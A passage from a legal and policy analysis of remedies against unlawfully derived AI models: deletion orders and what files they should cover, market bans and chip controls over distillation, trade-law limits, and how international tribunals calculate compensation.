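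Supporters of deletion often call it "algorithmic disgorgement", after the remedy that makes wrongdoers give up their profits. Wilf-Townsend objects that disgorgement takes only the profit attributable to the wrong, while deletion also takes what the company made lawfully. This problem did not show up in the FTC's early cases, because Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum had apparently built specialised tools that drew most of their value from the unlawful data.

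Wilf-Townsend would have a court start with a rough estimate of the model's value and how much of it came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is usually appropriate. If only a small share did, the court should ask whether the defendant knowingly broke the law, how the harm of leaving the model in use compares with the harm of deleting it, and whether a milder remedy would work, such as output filters, further training or a compulsory licence. Another possible remedy is unlearning, which changes a model to remove the influence of some of its training data, but current methods do this imperfectly and can make the model worse. An outsider may also be unable to verify the result.

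In one analogy, Wilf-Townsend considers a building that extends slightly onto a neighbour's land. If the builder made an honest mistake, the intrusion is small and removal would be very expensive, courts usually let the building stand and award money. They are much less likely to do so if the builder knew. The firm in B could hardly have fine-tuned a copy of M by mistake, but it might have bought M-3's training text from a supplier without knowing that M had generated 5% of it.

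Kaminski objects that valuing the unlawful share would bring back the problem deletion was supposed to avoid. Regulators like deletion partly because they don't have to put a price on the harm or the company's gain. The objection is strongest for models like M-3, where nobody knows what 5% of the text contributed, and weak for M-1, since no expert is needed to show that a lightly fine-tuned copy owes nearly everything to the original.

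### The case for deletion as a deterrent

Supporters of a strict rule reply that companies usually collect data to build something with it, so a company that pays a fine but keeps the model may still profit. When the FTC fined Google in 2019 over children's data on YouTube, Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, partly because the fine did not address the algorithm Google had improved with that data. Another commissioner, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, wrote that companies would learn from deletion that illicit collection was "not worth it". Gesser and colleagues add that one tainted dataset may have gone into several models, and one model's outputs may have trained others, so deletion can affect a company's whole product line.

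Suppose a firm can make an unlicensed derivative for $10 million and expects it to earn $100 million. It sees a 50% chance that a tribunal will rule against it before any money comes in. If losing means paying $30 million and keeping the model, the firm expects to gain 100 − 15 − 10 = $75 million. If it has to delete the model after losing, it expects to gain 50 − 10 = $40 million. Deletion removes much of the incentive, but the firm would still go ahead unless it also expected to pay more than $80 million after losing.

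Deletion deters better than a modest fine, but it is not enough by itself where a violation is unlikely to be found. The deterrence argument suits a legislature better than an interstate tribunal, because the burden test in Article 35 leaves little room for making an example of one firm to discourage others. B's parliament could adopt a stricter rule for its own companies, and states drafting a treaty could include one.

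### Deletion for how a model was made or how it is used

The law scholar Christina Lee argues that the FTC has used deletion as two different remedies, and Kaminski finds the argument convincing. In the Cambridge Analytica case, the FTC objected to how the company had made its models, and deletion kept it from profiting from them. In the Rite Aid case, the FTC also objected to how the company was using face recognition on its customers. Lee compares deletion for harmful use to a product recall, which requires a dangerous defect but no proof that the maker did anything wrong. Recalls can also escalate, from warning labels and small repairs to refunds and a halt in production.

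What the order should cover depends on which of these A has in mind. If A objects to the lack of a licence, a derivative that does nothing useful is still unlawful, and the firm's excellent safety record is irrelevant. If A controls M because M can find flaws in power station software, the order should depend on what each derivative can do. A version of M-1 compressed so heavily that it can no longer find those flaws would be a poor target for deletion. A would also have reason to worry about lawful models with the same ability, but a finding of unlawful derivation gives A no claim against them.

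Lee's main criticism of deletion is that several companies usually contribute to one AI system, so deleting a model may barely affect the wrongdoer while disabling the products of people who built on the model in good faith. This criticism applies to M-3, because the firm could continue with its other products while a hospital in a third country that had adapted M-3 might lose a working system. M-1 and M-2 don't raise this problem because only the firm has them.

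### Whether a model contains a copy

Copyright law offers another way to decide what to destroy. American courts may order the destruction of unlawful copies and of items used to make them. Wilf-Townsend notes that The New York Times relied on this power when it asked a court to order the destruction of every OpenAI model that incorporates its articles. German and English courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies. Whether such an order can cover a model depends largely on whether the model's weights count as a copy of the works it was trained on.

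The conflicting decisions on ChatGPT and Stability AI's image model both came in November 2025. The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society that had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT produced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that training had fixed the lyrics in the model's weights and that this was legally a reproduction, even though no one could identify which weights held a given line. The ruling was open to appeal.

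A week earlier, Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court in London ruled in a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images. She accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but held that a model which had never stored Getty's pictures was not one. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point. The two decisions conflict less than they appear to, because the Munich court had evidence that the model had reproduced particular texts almost word for word.

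Both courts looked at what the weights contain, whereas the FTC's formula depends on how the company made them. The difference hardly matters for M-1, because each of its weights is a weight of M plus a small change. M-1 therefore contains M in a much plainer sense than ChatGPT contains a song. The Munich approach might treat M-3 as a copy of any M-written passages that users can get it to repeat, but containing text that M produced is very different from containing M. A court that destroyed only copies would therefore have no ground for destroying M-3 as a copy of M, even though M helped to train it.

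The treaty between A and B avoids part of this dispute by counting training on a listed model's outputs as derivation. M-3 is therefore unlawful, but the treaty does not settle whether the firm must delete it.

### A checklist of files

Developers keep many other files alongside each model, and some are at least as useful as the model itself. The order should cover each of the following, including backups, on every machine the firm owns or rents.

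| File | What the order should cover |
|---|---|
| The source model | Every copy of M, complete or partial |
| Derivatives' weights | M-1 and M-2 under any file name, in any format, encrypted or not |
| Checkpoints | Every checkpoint saved after M's weights entered the work |
| Optimiser states | Everything saved so that training can resume |
| Compressed versions | Versions with fewer bits per weight or fewer weights |
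| Adapters | Add-on files trained on M or a derivative, and any record of the differences between two models |
| Generated training data | Answers, probabilities and ratings collected from M or from a covered derivative |
| Later models | Models that start from covered weights, and models trained on covered outputs if the contribution is large enough |
| Customers' copies | A sworn list of recipients, notice to each of them, and deletion wherever B's law or the firm's contracts allow it |

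Fine-tuning gradually moves the weights away from M, so the earliest checkpoint is closest to M. If A is mainly concerned that the firm has M, an order that covers only the finished M-1 would leave the firm with checkpoints that are closer to M.

Optimiser states are values that the training program stores for each weight, such as a running average of its recent adjustments. M has 1 TB of weights, or 500 billion at two bytes each. A common method stores two running averages per weight at four bytes each, which adds 4 TB. It also keeps a more precise four-byte copy of every weight, which adds 2 TB, and developers often save that copy in the same file as the averages. A firm that deleted everything labelled "model" but kept everything labelled "optimiser" could still have all of its weights, at higher precision than the copy it deleted.

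An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without changing the original file. For a layer with 10,000 × 10,000 weights, or 100 million, a typical adapter might hold two tables of 10,000 × 16 numbers each, or 320,000 in all, which is 0.32% of the layer. The order should cover the adapter even though it contains very little of M and won't run without its base model. If the firm later obtained M again, it could use the adapter to restore all of the specialised work within minutes.

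The order should also cover M's stored answers, because the firm could train a replacement for M-3 on them without using M again. Some developers save the probabilities a model gave to each possible next word. These carry more information than the answers alone and make distillation more efficient, so the order should name them too.

The order should end with a general clause covering any file that would let someone rebuild a covered model, alone or together with other files, because no list will anticipate every case. For example, a firm could add random numbers to M's weights and store the sum in one file and the random numbers in another. Either file alone would look like noise, but subtracting the random numbers from the sum would recover M. The order should also state that the firm may keep L, ordinary software, its own lawful training data, and the hashes and sealed copies preserved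 as evidence. Everalbum's order is a good example of how to handle evidence, because it required the company to describe whatever it kept, name the legal obligation that prevented deletion, and confirm deletion within 30 days after the obligation ended.

The order should distinguish customers who received the model's files from those who only used the model over the internet. The firm can cut off online users by deleting its own copy, but customers who have the weights on their own machines have to delete them themselves.

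### How far the order should go for M-1, M-2 and M-3

A drafter could require the firm to delete every model that M contributed to, or only those it contributed to substantially, or could let the firm keep a version retrained without the tainted part. The three rules lead to the same result for M-1 and M-2, but to different results for M-3.

| Rule | M-1 | M-2 | M-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any contribution | Delete | Delete | Delete |
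| Substantial contribution | Delete | Delete | Keep, unless M's outputs gave it an important ability |
| Retraining without M | Delete; the firm may fine-tune a lawful model instead | Delete; the firm still has L | Replace with a version trained on the other 95% of the text |

A rule that covers any contribution from M, however small, works well for models made from M's weights. Suppose the firm had mixed in only 1% of M, so that each weight of the merged model was 0.01M + 0.99L. Anyone with L could subtract 0.99L and multiply by 100 to recover M, although this would also multiply the rounding errors by 100. In one common 16-bit format, rounding typically shifts a weight by around 0.16%, so if M and L have weights of similar size, the recovered weights would be off by about 16%. That error is somewhat larger than the error from 4-bit compression, and the result might still be a damaged but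 working copy of M. A threshold of 10% or 20% would let the firm keep the merged model, and there is no good reason to allow that.

If the same rule covers outputs, it has no natural stopping point. If a stranger trains a new model on text of which 5% came from M-3, then by a simple count 0.25% of that text traces back to M. If someone trains another model on the new model's outputs in the same proportion, the share falls to 0.0125%. The internet already contains so much AI-written text that almost any large new model could derive partly from a listed one. B could not prevent this, and A's own developers would probably be in breach as well.

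A deletion order should cover a model trained on M's outputs only if those outputs contributed substantially to it. The share of training text is a poor measure of contribution, because a few thousand worked solutions may teach a model more than a million routine sentences. A better measure is how much the outputs improved the ability for which A controls M. If A is worried about flaws in power station software, experts should test whether M's outputs made M-3 noticeably better at finding them, and disregard improvements in unrelated abilities such as writing poetry.

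The firm should bear the burden of proof wherever its own records would settle the matter. Gesser and colleagues already advise companies to document what goes into their models, since a regulator may ask them to prove that a model is clean. If the firm can't show what it trained a model on, the tribunal could presume that M's contribution was substantial.

Retraining gives the most direct evidence of what M contributed to M-3. If the firm trains M-3 again without M's outputs and changes nothing else, the difference between the two versions is a fair estimate of that contribution. But a full repeat would cost about as much as the first run, and Wilf-Townsend cites estimates that training GPT-4 cost around $78 million. Experts could instead train two much smaller models, one with M's outputs and one without. This would be cheap, but small models don't always respond to training data as large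 ones do.

The order should therefore cover M-1 and M-2 outright, with every related file on the checklist.

For M-3, the order should require the firm to delete the text it obtained from M and leave that text out of its next model. It should not require full retraining straight away, because the firm would spend tens of millions of dollars replacing a file that anyone can still download. If the smaller experiments showed that M's outputs had given M-3 a dangerous ability, A would have a better case for making the firm stop using M-3 and retrain.

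## Withdrawing a model from markets and cutting off its supplies

Making the firm delete M-3 would achieve little while anyone can download it again, but A can still try to limit how people use it. A government can ban sales of a model, keep it out of public contracts, order websites to take it down, or deny its developer the chips needed to run it and train a successor. These measures leave the weights in existence, but unlike deletion, A can impose them on its own territory without B's help and lift them if the firm complies.

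Most of these measures don't depend on the tribunal's finding. A domestic authority applies its own legal test, which may be unrelated to how the firm made the model.

### The European Commission's power of withdrawal

The European Union's AI Act contains the most explicit power. Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. Under the Act's timetable, this power has applied since 2 August 2026, so little practice has had time to develop. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

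The Commission would normally begin by demanding documents. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model, including by examining source code. It may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the model is one "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models, and the provider offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. The provider has a right to be heard and can go to the EU courts.

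The measure must be "necessary and appropriate". Read with the rest of the article, this seems to require either that the provider has broken its duties under the Act or that the evaluation has raised serious concern about a risk to the Union as a whole. Unlawful derivation from another state's model meets neither condition.

A could try an indirect route through the Act's requirement that providers publish a summary of their training data, which applies even to openly released models. The Commission's template for the summary covers data generated by other AI models, so the firm broke the Act if it left out M's outputs. But the obvious remedy is to make the firm complete the summary, not withdraw the model. The Commission would have a better case for withdrawal if M-3 could find flaws in power station software, though that case would also apply to a lawful model with the same ability.

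### Import bans and digital goods

Section 337 of the US Tariff Act of 1930 allows the International Trade Commission (ITC) to bar imported goods because of unfair competition. A company files a complaint, an administrative judge hears the case, and a final decision often takes about a year and a half. In a trade secret case, the complainant must prove misappropriation and actual or threatened injury to an American industry. The ITC must also consider the public interest, and the President has 60 days to disapprove an order.

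The US can block imports even when the wrong happened abroad. In *TianRui* (2011), a US appeals court upheld an import ban on railway wheels that a Chinese company had made in China using an American company's trade secrets.

However, Section 337 covers only the importation of "articles". In *ClearCorrect* (2015), a company in Pakistan designed digital models of patients' teeth and sent the files to Texas, where its American partner used them to make dental aligners. The same appeals court held, by two votes to one, that "articles" are material things, so the ITC had no power over files sent electronically. On that reading, customs officers could stop a hard drive containing M-3, or a robot with M-3 installed, but nobody could use Section 337 to stop a download of the model. The robot might still get through if its maker was not named in the case, because an ordinary exclusion order covers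 only the named companies' products.

### American measures over distillation

The United States took a number of steps against distillation in 2026, but almost none were binding on the Chinese companies. On April 23 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, signed a memorandum, NSTM-4. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum accused entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. In it, the administration promised to share information with American developers and to "explore" ways of holding foreign actors accountable, but imposed no penalty. The State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message the next day.

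On July 21 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft" (Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). The next day Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its new model, Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Yet by mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, over distillation, according to Zhou (2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). American suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to a listed company, and these licences are hard to get.

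The US delay in blacklisting DeepSeek shows that a government may decline to use a power for diplomatic reasons even after its own experts have recommended it, though the case is not mainly about distillation. On June 17 Reuters reported that an interagency committee had approved listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but that the administration had held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. A State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

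Congress has considered going further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced on April 15, defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must evade access controls, use fraudulent credentials, or break terms of service that specifically forbid training on the outputs. Officials could infer that purpose from the number and pattern of queries, coordinated accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule.

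If the bill became law, the government would have 180 days to determine who had carried out such attacks, and would publish their names. A committee would vote on whether to add companies to the Entity List, but only those identified after that first assessment. The President could also freeze the American property of any company identified, including for earlier attacks. The penalties apply to companies rather than models, so they would not require anyone to stop using a derivative. The bill defines an attack in terms of querying a model, which fits M-3 much better than M-1, because the firm made M-1 from a copy of the weights.

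*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, sets out two criticisms of the US bill on AI model theft. Terms of service vary and change often, so they are an unstable basis for federal sanctions. The public list also requires too little evidence and may rely on what AI companies disclose about their competitors. The proposed solution is to base sanctions on deliberate account fraud together with systematic extraction, and to publish a summary of the evidence for each name on the list. Both changes seem sensible, particularly for a state that expects to defend its sanctions before a tribunal.

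The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on April 22. In June its sponsor offered it as an amendment to the 2027 defence bill (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). It was still not law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. If it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

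### The rule on chips

The United States already restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries and use them over the internet. On November 15, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a rule requiring licences for such access to large amounts of computing power. This was the binding measure of 2026. It was an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has finished considering public comments, and The Business Times reported that it took effect on November 19.

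BIS presented the rule as closing a loophole in existing chip controls, and its announcement did not mention distillation. The rule is badly targeted as a remedy for unlawful derivation, because it can cut off a company that has never distilled anything and lets a distiller keep the chips it already owns. It could still limit what a distiller does next, since training a successor and serving millions of customers both take a lot of computing power, but it would not affect a finished model that someone else runs elsewhere.

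### Whether Chinese releases have slowed

The reported delay to Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, is the main evidence that these measures are working. The Business Times reported on November 26 that Z.AI had planned to release it that month but had missed the date. An anonymous source blamed the delay partly on safeguards against distillation and said the chip rule could push the launch to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expected to need a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

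The claims about the chip rule were still forecasts, because the rule was only a week old, and Moonshot's forecast depended on a complete cut-off that had not happened. The distillation claim concerns a delay that had already occurred, but it relies on that one source. GLM-5.5 is about four times the size of the model behind Z.AI's previous release, and a much larger training run can be delayed for many reasons. Nobody outside the company can tell when it would have finished without the safeguards.

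If distillation safeguards caused some of the delay, the American developers deserve most of the credit, since the government had penalised nobody for distillation. Zhou reports that Anthropic restricted what users could do with conversation histories, banned tens of thousands of accounts and said it had cut the amount of reasoning text that distillers could extract from Claude by 90 to 99%. That figure does not measure how much worse the distillers' own models became.

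Z.AI is evidence that blacklisting has limits. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, says the company, also known as Zhipu, is already on the Entity List. Z.AI still released another model, GLM-5.4, on November 23. Fedasiuk's prediction that stopping distillation would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress looks about right.

### Public buyers and hosting services

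A government has more control over what it buys. On October 1 two members of the House introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar federal agencies from using or buying models from "foreign entities of concern". According to Zhou, agencies would also have to remove such models from existing systems and could not buy software that relied on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The White House budget office would have 60 days to write the rules.

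Section 1651 of the Senate's 2027 defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Defense Department. It names ten developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and also covers "derivative models" substantially derived from their models by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. Neither proposal was law when Zhou wrote in mid-October.

The Senate's definition is close to what A needs, but both American bans depend on who developed the model, not on whether they did so unlawfully. A could write a rule that names M-1, M-2 and M-3 and requires suppliers to declare whether they use them. The word "substantially" causes the same problem here as in a deletion order, because a supplier that built on M-3 may not know how much of its product derives from M. Suppliers would find it much easier to declare the immediate base model, since they usually know which file they downloaded.

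Removing a model from hosting services requires a different legal basis. In the EU, the Digital Services Act sets out what an order against illegal content must contain, including the legal basis, the reasons and the exact location of the file. But another law must make the file illegal, and a treaty between A and B does not do that in a third state. A host can also remove a model under its own terms of service, which is quicker but leaves the decision to a private company.

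American sanctions could also affect hosting. According to Just Security, freezing a developer's property would affect its payments, licences and hosting arrangements, and even an Entity List designation would make cloud companies screen their dealings with the developer and its affiliates. However, the sanctions law exempts "informational materials" such as books and films, and in 2020 federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok partly because of that exemption. A host could argue that the exemption also covers published weights, but it is hard to predict whether a court would agree.

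### Why a recall fails after an open-weight release

The AI Act defines recall of an AI system as getting it returned, taken out of service or disabled. The firm can't do any of these to copies of M-3 on other people's computers. Car recalls work because the maker can trace most of the cars through dealers and registrations, and owners have a reason to bring them in. The firm has no similar way to trace copies of an open-weight model like M-3, which runs without contacting it, and the people who downloaded the model would gain nothing by giving it up.

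The House Homeland Security Committee notes that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without any disclosure of where it came from. A hosting service could use hashes to block exact copies of M-3, but not altered ones.

Still, running a large model is harder than storing one. A 750-billion-parameter model needs about 1,500 GB of memory for its weights alone. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 GB, so the model would need 11 of them, or about three if someone first compressed the weights to 4 bits each. If M-3 is that large, most people will use it through paid services, which have addresses and bank accounts that court orders can target.

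| Where M-3 is | What a state can do | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Model-hosting site | Order the site to remove the file | Renamed or altered copies, and sites in other states |
| Paid service | Ban sales to customers in its territory and block payments | Services sold elsewhere |
| Government system | Refuse to buy it and require suppliers to replace it | Products whose makers don't know their origin |
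| Private computer | Publish a notice, or make use an offence | Nearly all private use |

These steps would reduce M-3's commercial value more than its danger. A company that wants a customer service assistant will probably switch to another model if its cloud provider drops M-3. Someone who wants to attack a power station needs only one copy of M-3 and enough rented chips to run it, and would be willing to break a procurement rule.

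### Whether trade law allows a ban

If A and B belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), a ban also has to comply with trade law. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade covers goods, such as robots with M-3 installed. Access to a model over the internet is more likely to count as a service, which the General Agreement on Trade in Services covers. Government procurement is largely exempt from both agreements' non-discrimination rules, so a ban on public purchases is much safer than a ban on private sales. However, a separate agreement on procurement binds the WTO members that have joined it, and only those members.

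For private sales, A must not treat B's services worse than similar services from other countries. Where A has promised to open a sector, it must also let foreign suppliers in and treat them no worse than its own. A ban on "models from B" would discriminate openly. A ban on every unlicensed derivative of a listed model, wherever its developer is based, would be easier to defend, though B could object that M-3 competes with lawful models and customers can't tell them apart. Even a neutral ban could break a promise to open the sector, since the WTO's Appellate Body treated an American prohibition on online betting as a quota of zero in *US – Gambling* (2005).

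A could then rely on the general exceptions, which allow measures necessary to protect public order or to enforce laws that comply with WTO rules. It should base the ban on its own law against unlicensed derivation, not on B's breach of their treaty. The Appellate Body held in 2006, in a dispute over Mexican taxes on soft drinks, that the equivalent exception for goods does not cover measures to make another state honour its international obligations.

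The ban must also be necessary, so a tribunal would ask how much it contributes to its aim and whether a milder measure would do. Free downloads of M-3 weaken A's case on necessity. A must also not apply the ban in an arbitrary or discriminatory way. The United States lost on this condition in the gambling case because it had not shown that its prohibition applied equally to American companies taking remote bets on horse races. A would face the same problem if its own developers distilled foreign models without consequences, as China's Ministry of Commerce has accused some American companies of doing.

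The security exception is broader. It lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in listed circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States has long maintained that each state judges for itself whether the exception applies.

A WTO panel disagreed in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), where Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking its goods from crossing Russian territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel held that it could decide objectively whether there was an emergency. It said that ordinary political or economic disputes do not qualify, but found that relations between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 did. Russia then had to identify its security interests in good faith, and its measures had to be at least plausibly connected to them. The panel accepted that Russia had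 met this standard.

On that approach, a loss of licence fees by A's developer would not be an emergency, however large the loss. Protecting power stations would count as an essential security interest, and a ban on M-3 would be plausibly connected to that interest if tests showed that M-3 had the dangerous ability. A would still have to prove that its relations with B had deteriorated into something like a crisis, and one act of unlawful derivation probably wouldn't be enough. If no exception applied, A could try to defend the ban as a countermeasure, which has its own conditions.

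States writing a treaty on derivation can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance that a party may ban a derivative after a finding. The agreement would not bind WTO members outside the treaty, whose companies might also sell services based on M-3.

### The cost to lawful users

A ban also affects people who did nothing wrong. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) relays these details from the House report and found no allegation of lawbreaking by Airbnb in the parts it reviewed. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, replacing a model like this can take months.

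Airbnb had also not paid a Chinese developer for the models. If the United States banned them, Airbnb would pay to switch models, and Alibaba would lose no revenue from the switch. Bans on using free models generally have this defect, because most of the cost falls on users rather than on the developer who broke the rules.

Suppose that 400 of M-3's 40,000 downloads led to working products, and that moving each product to another model costs $50,000. A ban on all use would cost those users $20 million. If the firm earns $2 million a year by selling access to M-3, a ban on the firm's own sales would end that income but leave everyone else's products running. For a mainly financial breach, A should ban the firm's sales first.

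For a dangerous model, A may have to ban use as well, and must then decide how quickly the ban takes effect. Just Security recommends wind-down periods and general licences to limit disruption. The House chairmen worry more about delay. They point out that Congress was warned about equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A can meet both concerns by banning new products built on M-3 as soon as the tribunal rules and giving existing users perhaps six months to switch. A hospital that can't switch safely in that time should be able to apply for longer.

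## Calculating compensation

A needs money from B for the sales that A's developer has already lost and for what A has spent on protecting itself, because neither deleting M-1 nor banning M-3 would recover those losses. The tribunal has to decide how much B should pay.

The basic rule comes from a 1928 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice (ICJ). Poland had taken over a German-owned nitrate plant at Chorzów in breach of a treaty with Germany. The court held that a state must undo the effects of its breach as completely as it can and bring about the situation that would probably have existed without it. Article 31 of the International Law Commission's Articles states this as a duty of "full reparation". The ICJ accepted that article as customary law, which binds states without a treaty, in *Armed Activities on the Territory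 of the Congo* (2022).

Unlike restitution, full reparation depends on what would have happened without the breach. B can therefore argue that the firm would have won the same customers with a model of its own. If the tribunal accepts this, it will find that M-1 caused little of the developer's loss. To rebut the argument, A would have to show how far behind the firm was, for example by testing its last lawful model.

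### Which losses count

Under Article 36, compensation covers any damage that has a financial value, including lost profits "insofar as it is established". Losses to a state's companies count, so A can claim what its developer lost. B may object that the developer should have sued in B's courts first, because Article 44 bars some claims until the company has tried local remedies. A can reply that B broke a promise to A itself. States drafting a treaty could avoid this dispute by waiving the requirement to try local remedies first.

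Tribunals are cautious about lost profits. According to the International Law Commission, they have awarded future profits mainly where a contract or a long record of dealings made the income fairly certain, and one tribunal refused them to a new business with no record of earnings. A developer therefore has a good claim if it has licensed M for three years and can name the customers who left for M-1, but a weak one if it had only planned to start selling M next year. The developer also can't claim both a fall in M's market value and its lost future profits, because a buyer would value M largely by those profits.

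Article 38 adds interest where full reparation requires it, and tribunals usually award simple interest.

Article 39 reduces compensation if the injured party's own wilful or negligent conduct contributed to the damage. The International Law Commission describes such conduct as a lack of due care for one's own property or rights. If A's developer had left a copy of M on a server without a password, a tribunal could reduce the award, though there is no fixed percentage for the reduction. It should not reduce the award merely because a skilled attacker got past reasonable defences.

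The developer may be unable to recover losses that it could have prevented by acting sooner, for example if it noticed the firm's fake accounts in March but didn't close them until September. A's government should also act promptly. In LaGrand, the ICJ criticised Germany for bringing its case so late, and said that it would have taken this into account if Germany had asked for compensation.

### How the ICJ has dealt with proof and amounts

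The International Court of Justice can award far less than a state claims. In *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2018), Costa Rica claimed about $6.71 million, before interest, after Nicaragua dug channels through a protected wetland and removed nearly 300 trees. Nicaragua said it owed no more than $188,504. The Court awarded $358,740.55, about 5% of the claim, plus $20,150.04 in interest.

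For each item, the Court asked whether the damage had occurred, whether it had a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" with the breach, and how much it was worth. It rejected the largest item, $3.09 million for staffing two new police posts, because the posts were not meant to monitor Nicaragua's activities and a state generally can't recover the regular salaries of its officials. It also refused $17,600 for two satellite images because the invoices did not show which area the images covered. Costa Rica also claimed $195,671.02 for building a dyke across one of the channels and checking it from the air. It could document most of that work, and received $185,414.56.

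The damage to the wetland was harder to value. Costa Rica claimed $2.88 million, while Nicaragua's main method gave at most $34,987. The International Court of Justice rejected both valuations. It took an alternative estimate of $84,296 from Nicaragua, found it too low in several respects and settled on $120,000 without giving a calculation. The Court reasoned that uncertainty about the extent of damage does not necessarily prevent an award. According to ESCR-Net, Nicaragua told the Court that it had paid the full amount on 8 March 2018, before the deadline.

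The *Armed Activities* case concerned far greater harm caused by Uganda's unlawful military operations in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) between 1998 and 2003. The DRC received about 3% of the compensation it claimed.

| Loss | Claimed | Awarded |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, injuries and other harm to people | $4.35 billion | $225 million |
| Property | $240 million | $40 million |
| Natural resources | $1.04 billion | $60 million |
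| Damage to the wider economy | $5.71 billion | Nothing |
| Total | $11.35 billion | $325 million |

The International Court of Justice could not work out how many people had died because of Uganda's breaches, although the evidence suggested between 10,000 and 15,000. It therefore awarded a "global sum" for each of the first three kinds of loss. It uses this method only in exceptional cases, when the evidence leaves no doubt that the breach caused substantial injury but does not allow a precise valuation. According to *ICJ Awards Democratic Republic of the Congo US$ 325 million*, a summary by the law firm Fietta, the Court also thought causation was easier to establish because the war was so long and so large.

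The Court was stricter where it expected the DRC to have records. It awarded nothing for damage to the national electricity company or to military property, because the government was close enough to both to have documented it.

The Court also considered whether Uganda could afford the total. Ventura's *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* explains that the Court spread the payment over five annual instalments of $65 million, from September 2022 to September 2026.

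A's developer is more like the electricity company than like villagers in a war zone. It has contracts, invoices and server logs, so a tribunal would probably expect exact figures from it. A global sum would be a poor substitute anyway, because tribunals tend to award less when they accept weaker proof.

The firm will hold some of the evidence, such as the list of M-1's customers. The ICJ applies the burden of proof flexibly where the respondent is better placed to establish a fact. It required Uganda to prove that its failures had not caused a particular injury in Ituri, the district Uganda had occupied. B is not an occupying power, but only B can compel the firm to disclose its records. If B doesn't do so, A should ask the tribunal to assume that M-1's customers would otherwise have bought M.

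### Lost lead and weakened security

A's largest claim may be that M-1 reduced its lead in AI. Suppose A's economists say that M-1 cut that lead from 18 months to six, and that this will cost the country's economy $20 billion. This closely resembles the DRC's claim for damage to its economy, which the International Court of Justice rejected because the DRC had neither shown a sufficiently direct and certain causal link nor provided a basis for even a rough estimate.

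A would have to prove that M-1 had narrowed the lead, and that the firm's own research, published papers and other companies' models had not. It would then have to show that the shorter lead reduced somebody's income. The dispute over how much distillation has helped Chinese developers suggests that the first step alone is hard. Even to get a global sum, A would have to prove that M-1 had caused a substantial loss. A would do better to claim for particular contracts that its companies lost to the firm.

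Weakened security has no market price, but responding to it costs money. Suppose A pays contractors $12 million to look for the flaws in power station software that M-1 could find, while government staff spend normal working hours worth $5 million on the same job. On the approach in the Costa Rica case, A could recover the $12 million if the work was a reasonable response to M-1, but it could not recover the $5 million unless it had paid overtime or hired extra people. A claim for a general upgrade of A's cyber defences would probably fail for the same reason as the claim for the police posts.

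States have negotiated payments for this kind of expense. When the nuclear-powered Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 fell on Canada in 1978, Canada claimed the cost of finding and removing the radioactive debris. The two governments settled in 1981 for 3 million Canadian dollars, about half the claim.

Even if A recovered all its spending, the firm could still misuse M-1 later. A tribunal would struggle to price that risk before any loss occurred, which is another reason for A to prefer deletion.

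### Harm without a price

Article 37 provides a third form of reparation, called satisfaction, for injuries to a state that cannot be valued in money. The responsible state may acknowledge the breach, express regret or apologise. Often a tribunal's declaration that the breach occurred is enough. In the Costa Rica case, the International Court of Justice had already held that declaring the breach of Costa Rica's sovereignty was adequate satisfaction for the non-material harm.

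A remedy can also include money. In the Rainbow Warrior case, the arbitrators recommended that France pay $2 million into a fund to promote friendly relations with New Zealand. But the International Court of Justice refused the DRC's requests for $100 million for non-material harm and $25 million for a reconciliation fund, because it considered that its other awards already covered the harm.

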